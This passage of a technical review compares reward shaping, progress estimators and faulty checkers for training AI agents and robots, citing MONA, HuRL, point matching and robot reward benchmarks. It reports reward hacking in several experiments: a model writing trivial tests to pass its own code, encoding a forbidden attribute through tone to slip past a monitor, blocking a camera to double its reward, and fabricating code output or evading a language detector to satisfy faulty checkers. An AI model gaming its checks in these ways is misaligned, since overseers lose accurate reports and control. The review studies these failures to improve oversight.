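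When all eight runs in a group fail, the agent still learns nothing, because every total is −0.1. If adding a progress score does change the results of a trainer like this, something other than the outcome must be making the totals differ between runs, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Shaping can therefore help only a learner that gives different steps different credit. Such a learner could credit each action with all the reward that follows it. In the failed repair above, the four actions would get −0.1, −0.4, −0.7 and −0.9. Each value is the outcome, 0, minus the score of the state in which the agent acted. That score is the same whichever action the agent takes there, so subtracting it doesn't change, on average, which action the learner favours. It can only change how noisy the learning signal is.

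Other learners put more weight on rewards that arrive soon after an action. They would at first credit the four actions with roughly +0.3, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.9. Shaping can speed up their learning because a useful action gets credit immediately. In this run, however, the submission also gets the blame for a mistake that came earlier. The learner corrects this over many runs, as it learns that states like the third one lead to failure.

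Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several standard algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ(s). The progress score therefore acts as a first guess that the learner can correct with experience.

### Learned scores as potentials

Two sets of robot experiments used the same learned or generated score in both ways, as a potential and as a direct reward. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, call their method PRM4RL. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and writes a short program that lists the subtasks, works out from the robot's state which one is under way, and returns the overall progress Φ(s). The reward at each step is

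γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + a bonus if the task is complete

The team trained simulated robot arms with five random seeds. On two of the harder tasks, getting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the comparison methods succeeded less than 15% of the time, while PRM4RL reached nearly 100%. When the team used the progress score itself as the reward at each step, instead of the change in the score, the total reward kept rising, but the success rate rose and then fell.

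Their formula treats the last state like any other, so a failed run keeps its final score. This matters little in runs of 500 steps with γ = 0.99, because the discount shrinks that score to 0.99^500, or 0.7%, of its size. With γ closer to 1 or with shorter runs, the same formula would reward near-success.

PRM4RL's progress functions could use the exact positions of the objects. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a much less reliable source, a small vision-language model. The model compared two images of a robot's workspace and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and a network learned a score from these choices. On seven tasks, the choices were right between 48% and 75% of the time, while always picking the same side would have been right 49.5% of the time. On four of the tasks, the model picked the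 second image in at least 80% of cases, regardless of what it showed.

The robot learned faster on all five main tasks when the learned score was used as a potential than it did with the sparse outcome reward alone. Adding the score directly to the outcome reward worked about as well on two of the tasks (opening a window and opening a microwave), but it kept the robot from learning a good policy on the other three (pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch). On two further tasks, where the model's choices were no better than chance, the potential still did slightly better than the outcome reward alone, while the direct reward did worse.

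The pair then replaced the vision-language model with labels of known accuracy and did 20 training runs at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. When every label was wrong, so that the score rewarded moving away from the goal, the robot learned more slowly at first but still learned to open the door. Labels began to speed up learning at about 60% accuracy. The robot could discover that the score was wrong because the simulator checked the outcome exactly and random movement sometimes opened the door. An agent that never completes its task by chance would have no such evidence.

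### What the theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but training may stop long before the learner finds that policy. Müller and Kudenko showed in 2025 that this can happen even with a perfect potential. In a 25 × 25 grid, they used the value function of the best policy as Φ, so that every best action earned 0 and every other action earned less. A learner whose estimates all started at 1 or at −1 did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps, whereas one whose estimates started at 0 found a good route quickly. When the estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the learner has to try them all. When they start at −1, the first mediocre action the learner tries looks better than the rest, and the learner tends to stay with it.

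Small steps of progress can also earn a negative reward when γ is below 1. The score has to rise by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ before F is positive. At a score of 0.9 with γ = 0.99, this minimum rise is 0.0091, so an agent that raises its score from 0.900 to 0.905 gets a reward of −0.004. On a task of 100 steps, the score rises by only about 0.01 per step on average, so much of the useful work near the end would earn a reward that is close to zero or negative.

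Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found a more serious drawback in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with extremely rare rewards. Agents usually make little headway in it without a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The team tested three ways to convert such a bonus into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, one of which subtracts the whole accumulated bonus at the last step. None of them beat the plain bonus, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The team's own method, which did beat it, adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would change which action looks best. It identifies those cases with learned estimates of value, so in practice its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. The experiment rewarded novelty rather than progress, but the same could happen with a progress reward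 that is subtracted before the agent has ever succeeded.

A score that ignores a necessary detour sends exploration the wrong way. The robot in the corridor example has to fetch a key from the far end before it can go through the door. It would lose 1 for each of its three steps towards the key and gain 1 for each of the six steps back to the goal. The total of +3 is the same for every route, as the theorem requires. But a new learner receives the losses first, and it may spend a long time at the locked door before it goes the other way.

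The estimator's score for a state may also change during training. Suppose the trainer adds 0.6 when the agent arrives at a state, then updates the estimator and subtracts only 0.5 when the agent leaves. The two no longer cancel, which leaves an extra reward of 0.1. The guarantee still holds if the trainer scores each visit once and uses that number for both arrival and departure. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the established guarantee covers fixed potentials, and whether it carries over to current systems depends on further conditions, because these systems reuse old experience, learn from their own estimates and rescale rewards during training.

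The most serious gap for an overseer is the outcome check. Shaping preserves the best policy under the check's reward, so a faulty repair that passes weak tests still earns 1. A progress score cannot correct this. Even if the estimator rightly gives a low score to a state where the agent has renamed the administrator's account, shaping cancels that penalty at the end of the run. This cancellation protects training from wrong scores, but it also removes the effect of correct warnings. For a warning to have an effect, the overseer has to build it into the outcome reward or act on it separately.

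### Progress credit for successful runs only

A trainer can also reward progress only if the run passes the outcome check. One way is to divide the outcome reward among the steps in proportion to the progress each one made. If a successful repair takes three useful steps of equal size, each gets a third of the reward. In a failed run every step gets 0, so a run that wrongly appeared close to success gets no reward, and there is nothing to subtract later.

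The rewards divided among a run's steps must add up to the same total for every successful run. If the trainer instead adds a bonus for every rise in the progress score, an agent that can finish the task will earn more by losing and regaining progress a few times before finishing. The outcome check keeps failed runs from earning rewards but does not prevent these wasted steps. It also leaves a group of eight failed runs with no training signal, as potential-based shaping does under GRPO.

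Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, get round this by using progress scores to find successful runs and outcome rewards to learn from them. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Copy the agent and train the copy for a while on step-by-step scores.
2. Let the copy attempt the tasks.
3. Discard the step scores for these runs and label each run with its real outcome.
4. Train the original agent on outcome rewards, with seven-eighths of the data from its own runs and one-eighth from the copy's, favouring the copy's most successful runs.

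The copy may learn bad habits from a flawed score, but the original agent learns from the copy's runs only according to how they ended. The team tested the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the method's success rate was 5.7% higher than with GRPO alone and 8.6% higher than with PPO, another standard method. On WebShop, the gains were 5.5% and 12%. Each update used the same number of runs as the comparison methods, but training the copy takes additional runs. The copy also needs somewhere safe to act, because a flawed score can lead it to do damage even if the original agent never imitates that behavior.

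### The lowest score instead of the sum

Process reward models have a mixed record as training rewards. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that these models are often better than outcome scorers at selecting among candidate solutions, but that in reinforcement learning, outcome rewards can do better and policies may severely exploit the step scores.

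Adding up the scores is part of the problem. Suppose one solution has ten trivial steps scored 0.9 and one wrong step scored 0.1, while another has five sound steps scored 0.8. The sums are 9.1 and 4.0, so the padded, wrong solution scores higher. PURE, a 2025 training method for mathematical reasoning, replaces the sum with a minimum, so that the value at any point in a solution is the lowest score still to come. The two solutions then get 0.1 and 0.8. Padding no longer helps, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

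The minimum suits scores for whether each step is sound, because one wrong step can spoil a proof. It suits progress scores poorly because they start low in every run, so the lowest is usually the first. It also makes the result for a run depend on a single score. If an agent has to break several tests while replacing a shared function, one low score in the middle of the run overrides all the others.

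Taking the minimum of the step scores also doesn't, by itself, make the reward depend on the outcome. If the scorer gives 0.9 to every step of a wrong solution, the minimum is 0.9. PURE limits what an agent can gain from many slightly inflated scores, but potential-based shaping cancels inflated scores of any size, provided that a separate check supplies the outcome.

### Rewarding known intermediate points

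In September 2026, Fu and colleagues proposed a progress reward that runs can keep even if they fail. Their method, progressive point matching, extracts a list of intermediate results from a reference solution to each training problem, ending with the final answer. φ(s) is the number of results on the list that the agent has reached so far. The trainer splits a run into segments and rewards each segment for the increase in φ it produced.

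Simply counting the points reached would favour runs that follow the reference closely. With ten points, a run that reaches the first nine and then fails would get 9, while a run that finds the answer by another route and passes only three of the intermediate points would get 4. Fu and colleagues solve this with a rule they call shortcutting, which also counts a point as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it. Since every point on the list leads to the final answer, reaching the answer counts as reaching them all, and the second run gets 10.

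This preserves the goal because the increases add up to the final value of φ, which is at most n and equals n only if the agent reached the answer. So if some policy always solves the problem, the policies with the highest expected reward are exactly those that always solve it.

This guarantee is much weaker than that of potential-based shaping. It covers the best policies but not the ranking of the rest, and it assumes that a perfect policy exists. Suppose instead that the best available policies are A and B. Policy A solves the problem 30% of the time and otherwise reaches two of the ten points. Policy B always reaches nine points but never answers. Their expected rewards are 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 for A and 9 for B, so training would favour B even though it never solves the problem.

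In return, the agent can learn from a group in which every run fails. The team compared several rewards on synthetic math problems, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model and the same amount of training for each reward. The columns show the number of steps from the given information to the answer.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| A language model's judgment of each segment's logic | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
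| Likelihood of the reference solution (Verifree) | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Point matching, one total per run | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, credit per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Other rewards did better on the short problems, but on the longest ones credit per segment succeeded roughly twice as often as each alternative. On real competition mathematics, the advantage mostly disappeared. A model trained with point matching solved 45.9% of held-out problems at the first attempt, against 44.1% with outcome rewards. It scored higher on one of two standard competition sets (37.9% against 35.4%) and lower on the other (53.5% against 56.0%).

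A further experiment used problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts. Point matching did best overall. When later given 16,000 tokens, models trained with a limit of 4,000 did better than models trained with a limit of 8,000. Fu and colleagues found that the 8,000-token models had learned to guess an answer early to finish in time. At 4,000 tokens no run could reach the answer, so all the reward came from intermediate points. They acknowledge that under such a tight limit the best policy is the one that makes the most partial progress. Training then rewards partial progress instead of solving the problem, though in this case it happened to teach useful habits.

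Applying the method to agents would take more than a list of milestones. In mathematics, a lemma stays proved, so φ never has to fall. But an agent can delete a file it has just repaired, and if φ counted every point the agent had ever reached, the agent would keep the credit for the repair. The method also needs a judge to decide which points a run has reached. For the mathematics problems, the judge was a Gemini model, with a prompt chosen so that its scores rose with the policy's real chance of success from each position. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86. Because failed runs keep their credit, a point that the judge wrongly counts as reached still earns reward when the run fails.

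## Why optimism helps search and harms training

An agent has to choose between two branches. It succeeds 60% of the time on the first, which the estimator correctly scores 0.6. The second is a dead end, but the estimator scores it 0.9. A search program tries the dead end first, finds no goal there and goes back to the other branch, so the false score wastes only some computation. A learner whose only reward is the score gets 0.9 for entering the dead end and 0.6 for entering the first branch, so it learns to choose the dead end every time.

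Now suppose the estimator scores the good branch too low, at 0.3. It scores the dead end 0 and a third branch 0.4, which is that branch's true value. The learner picks the third branch and loses 0.2. A search that stops once its best solution beats every remaining score, as A\* does, loses the same 0.2. An estimate that is too low can therefore make both miss a better solution. An estimate that is too high only slows the search, but it can leave the learner with nothing.

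### Admissible means optimistic

Planning uses costs and reinforcement learning uses rewards, so an estimate that is "too high" is pessimistic in planning but optimistic in reinforcement learning. For example, if every step earns a reward of −1, the value of a state is minus its distance from the goal.

| Estimate for a state 10 steps from the goal | As a cost | As a value | How the state looks |
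|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | −10 | as it is |
| Admissible | 7 | −7 | better than it is |
| Pessimistic | 13 | −13 | worse than it is |

An admissible heuristic never overestimates cost, so it never underestimates value, while a pessimistic heuristic never overestimates value. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call the two properties opposites and conclude that inadmissible heuristics are the desirable ones for learning a policy.

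### Replacing part of the future with an estimate

Their method, HuRL, speeds up learning on long tasks by letting a heuristic stand in for part of the future. The heuristic h(s) guesses the most reward that any policy could still collect from state s. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the learner relies on it:

new reward = r + (1 − λ) γ · expected h(next state)

new discount = λγ

With λ = 1, the heuristic has no effect and the learner trains on the original task. With λ = 0, the learner evaluates each action only one step ahead, by adding its immediate reward to the heuristic's score for the next state. Values in between shorten the horizon, which is how far into the future rewards affect a decision.

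The two branches show how much λ matters. Suppose each branch passes through n states with the same score before the run ends, and set γ to 1 for simplicity. The good branch is worth 0.6 to the learner whatever λ is. The dead end is worth

0.9 × (1 − λ^n)

so the learner prefers it whenever λ^n is below 1/3. If each branch has one state, that happens for any λ below 0.33. With 10 states the threshold is 0.90, and with 100 states it is 0.99. On a long task, even a learner that leans only slightly on the estimate can end up in the dead end.

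HuRL is designed to raise λ towards 1 during training, so that learning relies on the heuristic early on and on real rewards later. Cheng and colleagues show that their modified task is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the discount cut from γ to λγ. The lower discount makes learning easier, but false scores no longer cancel over a run as they would under the full discount.

### Why overestimates are harder to bound

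Cheng and colleagues split the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one into two parts:

shortfall = regret + bias

Regret measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the modified task. Bias is the loss from training on the modified task instead of the original. A smaller λ makes the modified task easier to learn, which lowers regret for a given amount of experience, but it also increases the bias caused by a bad heuristic.

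If the heuristic is within ε of the true value in every state, the bias is at most ε × ((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))². With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is about 35ε, so even small errors could matter. A second bound separates the errors by direction. The bias is at most (1 − λ)γ times the sum of

- the underestimates in the states that the best policy passes through, discounted by λγ, and
- the overestimates in the states that the learner itself visits, discounted by γ.

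The underestimates concern one fixed set of states. The overestimates concern wherever the learner happens to go, and training can steer it towards the overrated states. The discounts differ as well. With the same γ and λ, the weights on the overestimates add up to 100 and those on the underestimates to about 17. (The bound measures overestimates against the best value in the modified task, which itself depends on the heuristic.)

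To remove the second sum, Cheng and colleagues introduce a condition on the heuristic. A heuristic is improvable if every state has at least one action for which

h(s) ≤ r + γ · expected h(next state)

If the discount is below 1, an agent that keeps taking such actions collects at least h(s) in total, so an improvable heuristic never overestimates the value. The last state of the dead end fails the test because its score is 0.9, but no action there earns a reward or leads to a state with a positive score.

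The 15-puzzle with tiles 14 and 15 swapped also fails this condition, although its Manhattan distance of 2 passed every consistency check. For an estimate of the moves remaining, the condition requires a move that lowers the score from 2 to at most 1, but both available moves raise it to 3. The robot at the locked door fails too, even though it can still reach its goal by going back for the key. A failure therefore shows that the estimate is too optimistic at that point, but not whether the agent is in a dead end or needs to take a detour.

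Improvability is also harder to check from a log than consistency. A single recorded step can refute consistency because it limits every action, whereas improvability requires only one suitable action, which the agent may never have taken.

To make a heuristic safer, the estimator has to lower its scores selectively, in the states where it has little evidence. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every score changes neither the regret nor the bias. If the estimator subtracts 0.2 from both branches, the scores become 0.4 and 0.7, and the dead end still scores higher. An offset like the one Sahay used to make search heuristics admissible, but with its sign reversed, would not help here either.

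Some algorithms that learn from recorded runs give low values to actions the records barely cover. Cheng and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm never rates an action above its reward plus the discounted score of the next state, its heuristic is improvable. Only underestimates along the best policy's path then contribute to the bound, and these are small if the records cover that path well.

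A useful heuristic can come from a bad policy. In a small example with ten squares in a row, scores from a policy that moved at random guided learning better than scores from a short-sighted one. The random policy earned even less from the start, but its scores rose in the same direction as the true values.

### Results on robots and games

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 training runs for each method. In one task, an arm had to reach a target and received no useful reward until it did. Their heuristic was based on the distance between the arm's tip and the target. HuRL learned the task much faster than the same learning algorithm without a heuristic. That algorithm struggled both on its own and with potential-based shaping.

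In the other four tasks, the robots received frequent rewards. The team saved 50 policies from an earlier training run, recorded their results and trained a network to predict the reward that followed each state. HuRL with this network generally learned faster, although the gain was small for one robot, and another may have settled on a worse way of moving.

Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. According to Cheng and colleagues, this happened because shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which the learning algorithm was sensitive, and did not shorten the horizon. But in Müller and Kudenko's experiments, shaping sped up learning on all five main robot tasks, so the effect depends on the learner and the potential.

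These experiments are better evidence about shortening the horizon than about pessimism. The team tried a crude pessimistic heuristic, which gave any state unlike the recorded ones the lowest return in the data. It helped slightly on one robot, did worse than the ordinary heuristic on two others, and gave no overall gain. The result does not refute the theory, because the heuristic did not meet the theorem's conditions. But it shows that a simple penalty for unfamiliar states may not be enough.

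Some tasks also largely lacked the safeguard of raising λ. On one walking robot, the best schedule kept λ near 0.95 throughout, so the learner never returned to the original task. Performance dropped when the team fixed λ above 0.98. The heuristic was good enough for this to work on that robot, but a false score would have kept influencing the learner until training ended.

Another test used 16 video games, which the agent saw only as images. With the same settings for every game, HuRL improved learning on half of them and roughly matched the ordinary method on most of the rest.

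### Using an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon for a different reason. They are concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for behaviour its designers would reject. Some hacks need several steps, such as disabling a check now in order to profit later. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, rewards each action with

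immediate reward + the overseer's approval

and trains the agent to maximise only that sum, with no credit for later rewards. The approval expresses how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. This has the form of HuRL with λ = 0, with the overseer's judgment in place of the heuristic, and Farquhar and colleagues note the similarity. But HuRL eventually hands control back to real outcomes, whereas MONA keeps them out for good.

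In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer rewarded tests for being valid and correct but did not check how much they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. When trained with the same rewards and a one-step horizon, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

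In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly in this artificial data, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way signalled nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

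The third experiment varied the horizon. In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it saw this happen. The agent could earn the reward twice by using one block to obstruct the camera. Longer horizons made this hack more likely. When the team added more noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which it did well without the hack.

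A short horizon does not make a progress estimator safe by itself, because the source of the approval also matters. In another version of the loan task, the team took the approval from rollouts, in which a frozen copy of the model completed the task and its result became the score. The hack returned because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy. Many progress estimators are trained on rollout labels of this kind and could pass on the same incentive.

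MONA also doesn't stop the agent from taking a single action that the overseer overrates. If the overseer scores the dead end 0.9, the agent still enters it. In the programming task, the model could have written code that returned the expected answers, which is a one-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and in January 2025 they advised developers to rely on monitoring for the systems that existed then.

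### Training against a score with a known error

To measure the harm an optimistic reward does, we need to know the true score of everything the model produces. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute that score. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target website. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. A language model writes a short explanation of the decision, and the exact score combines two measures: how many of the features it cites matter, and how fully it covers a set sufficient to settle the decision.

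The team then replaced this exact score with flawed ones. The sufficiency score measures only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Citing every feature is always enough, so padding doesn't lower the score. A recall score has a similar weakness, because it rewards covering the relevant features without penalising irrelevant ones. An outcome-only score depends on whether the explanation states the right decision, regardless of the reasons given.

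Before training, the team audited each score on prepared explanations. The selection error is how often the flawed score ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. The signed gap is the average of the flawed score minus the exact score, so a positive gap means optimism. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each score. The model's exact score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two training runs.

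| Score used as reward | Selection error | Signed gap | Exact score after training | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| A language model as judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |
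| Outdated access rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |

In the first sufficiency run, the flawed score on new cases ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three would have been enough. The outcome-only score failed because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. All eight explanations in a group therefore received the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

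The last two rows show that an inaccurate score can be harmless if it ranks explanations correctly. The score based on outdated rules was too low on average, but it seldom ranked the worse explanation higher, and the model improved about as much as it did with the exact score.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic errors do more damage than pessimistic ones. In this first set of runs, the raw results do not show that. The recall score and the random errors had almost the same selection error, one optimistic and the other pessimistic, and the random errors did slightly more damage. The difference appears only after an adjustment for steps without a signal:

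damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

Here β was 1.81 for optimistic scores and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of 2.3. Optimistic scores often reach their maximum and stop providing a training signal, which limits the harm they do. The formula corrects for this.

The evidence is clearer in the replication, for which the team rewrote the training program and used different hardware. Compared with training on the exact score, training on sufficiency did worse by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, and training on recall did worse by 0.122. Random errors in 15% of features lowered the result by only 0.018 and 0.012. The ratio of the two β values was 3.2, but its interval was wide, from 1.0 to 10.5.

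The size of the damage did not replicate. Sufficiency caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten replication runs with varied models and settings. In three of those ten, the loss was within two standard errors of zero. Changes to the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of initial training did not explain the difference. An audit of this kind may therefore detect a dangerous score, but it cannot yet predict how large the loss will be.

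The study also evaluates explanations of single decisions rather than progress on a task, so no state leads to another and there are no dead ends. Its largest models had about 4 billion parameters. The results support the general argument about optimistic rewards, but the study did not test that argument on a progress estimator.

### Whether the learner can produce the error

The direction of an error matters less if the model cannot learn to cause it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses checkers that make random mistakes. Let J be the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The model learns if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, as does one that accepts half of the correct answers and no wrong ones. The theory predicts that training will progress at about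 the same rate with both.

In practice, false acceptances lower scores somewhat more than false rejections do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites results from that paper's programming experiments. At J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when the errors were mostly false rejections and 14.6 when they were mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a correct checker.

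The difference grows when errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. One accepted any answer containing "python". The model began to write code and invent its output, and its success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Another accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model could add that word and still reason correctly, so its success rate levelled off at 64.3% instead of collapsing.

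In the third fault, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, much like a progress score that rates a nearly finished task as finished. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, nearly all rewards were the same, and learning stalled. A version that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse final results. Ranking the two checkers by their error rates before training would have put the worse one first.

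False rejections mostly slowed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Optimism that a model cannot exploit may do no harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examine programming problems whose tests accept some wrong solutions. They report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged, and that false acceptances did not become more common over 800 training steps. A long agent task gives a model many more ways to reach a false score, but Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents with such checkers and measured the effect.

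### What pessimism costs

False rejections can also do more harm than false acceptances. Arunkumar and colleagues report that Mitsuhashi and others (2026) found this when they added random errors in both directions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

One likely reason is that rejecting a success does more harm when successes are rare. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success 34% of the time. If the checker rejects half of all correct answers, only 18% of groups contain an accepted success, so training loses nearly half of the useful groups. *TinyV* (2025) measures this loss using the share of problems on which a group has both accepted and rejected attempts. Wrong rejections can also fall mainly on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6%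 in the easiest.

The measured losses are modest when the checker rejects only some of the correct answers. In the TinyV experiments, using a small model to recheck rejected answers raised final performance by 2.6 to 2.8 points. But Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in one area, the model being trained cannot learn that area at all. An estimator that gave a low score to every repair in an unfamiliar programming language would have the same effect, and more training would not help.

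Pessimism about unfamiliar states also discourages new solutions. Suppose a new route succeeds 90% of the time but gets a score of 0.2 because nothing like it appears in the records, while a familiar route succeeds 60% of the time and gets 0.6. A learner that follows only the score stays with the familiar route. Under HuRL, the new route becomes the better choice once λ^n exceeds 4/7, which for 100 steps means a λ above 0.994, but the agent still has to try the new route often enough to learn that it is better.

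MONA never makes that correction. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by how useful it looked would probably have given it a low score, and a MONA agent would have learned not to play it. Rewarding AlphaGo for surprising moves that won was safe because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. When an agent repairs software and the tests are weak, a surprising change that passes them might be a better solution or a way round the tests, and the final reward would be the same in both cases.

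## States that look close to success but are wrong

Researchers made most of those checkers faulty on purpose. Existing progress estimators also give false credit, meaning high scores for failed runs, before training pushes an agent towards their errors. This happens mainly because a failed run can look like a successful one, the estimator can miss a requirement in the instructions, or a run can do damage unrelated to its distance from the goal.

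### Four cases from real robots

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The team is different from the one behind Robometer. Trained policies controlled the robots, so the failures were not staged. Annotators marked each moment when a robot completed or undid part of its task, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that can fall as well as rise. The benchmark focuses on four cases where a usual sign of success is misleading.

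An agent can go through the motions of a task without having the intended effect. In one run, a robot moves as if watering a plant but doesn't water it. Six of the nine evaluators plotted for this run kept or raised their scores after the failed attempt.

The object or destination can also be wrong. In one case, a robot picked up a product, carried it and released it smoothly, but into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's score kept rising and ended at full marks.

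A robot can also undo its own progress. In one video, it shelves a book and later sweeps both the book and the shelf off the table. Scores from five of the nine evaluators fell almost to zero, but scores from two ended higher than before the accident.

In the last case, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it, but its wrist camera shows only the front of the drawer and misses the key moment. Claude Opus 5.5 gave this run 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, so the wrist-camera score wrongly rejected a success.

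### Agreement with time, and setbacks

The study covered 27 evaluators: 19 built for robots, seven general vision-language models, and one model that chooses among fixed answers. The general models either compared two neighbouring frames or scored all the frames of a video in order.

The Robometer experiments showed that an estimator's scores can rise with time in successful videos even if it ranks attempts badly. Liang and colleagues added a control that ignores the video and returns the share of time that has passed. Its correlation with time is 1.000, higher than that of any real evaluator.

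A harder test is whether the score falls when the robot loses ground. At one-second intervals, the reference score changed 17,381 times, and 1,702 of those changes were falls. Recall is the share of these falls that an evaluator reported. Precision is the share of its reported falls that were real. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The elapsed-time control never reports a fall, so its F1 is 0. The best F1 from a single camera was 0.366, which GPT-6.1 Sol achieved when it scored whole videos. It caught 24% of the falls, and 74% of the falls it reported were real. When it compared pairs of frames instead, it caught 36% of the falls, but only 33% of those it reported were real.

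The table adds two measures of the final score. The ranking column shows how well final scores order attempts at the same task, on a scale from −1 to 1. The false-credit column shows the share of 34 failed runs whose final score reached the median for completed runs of the same task. These failed runs had motion but no effect, or involved the wrong object or destination.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | F1 on setbacks | Ranking of attempts | False credit |
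|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 0.695 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.354 | 0.646 | 12% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.252 | 0.572 | 3% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.214 | 0.473 | 9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.272 | 0.261 | 50% |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.182 | 0.081 | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 0.169 | 0.120 | 72% |

Two other evaluators, Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B and LRM-8B, also gave false credit to 56% of the failed runs. About half of the completed runs reach the median for completed runs, so an evaluator that gave false credit to 50% of the failures separated them from successes no better than chance. The low figures also need some caution, because the gap between 3% and 12% is only three of the 34 runs, and a threshold low enough to accept most successes would accept more failures.

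VLAC-Cut detected setbacks better than any other single-camera robot evaluator but still gave half of the failures a success-level score. Over 90% of the setbacks came from failed attempts, drops and faulty releases. The most important setbacks are those in which the robot loses something it had already achieved, and VLAC-Cut detected only 15% of these, compared with 55% for Robometer. These percentages are rough because there were only 66 such setbacks, all from seven runs.

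Liang and colleagues also looked at the 131 runs in which the reference score fell at some point or ended below completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the state of the task in most of these runs. The difference between the two correlations was usually small, though, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

### Why the final score is more reliable

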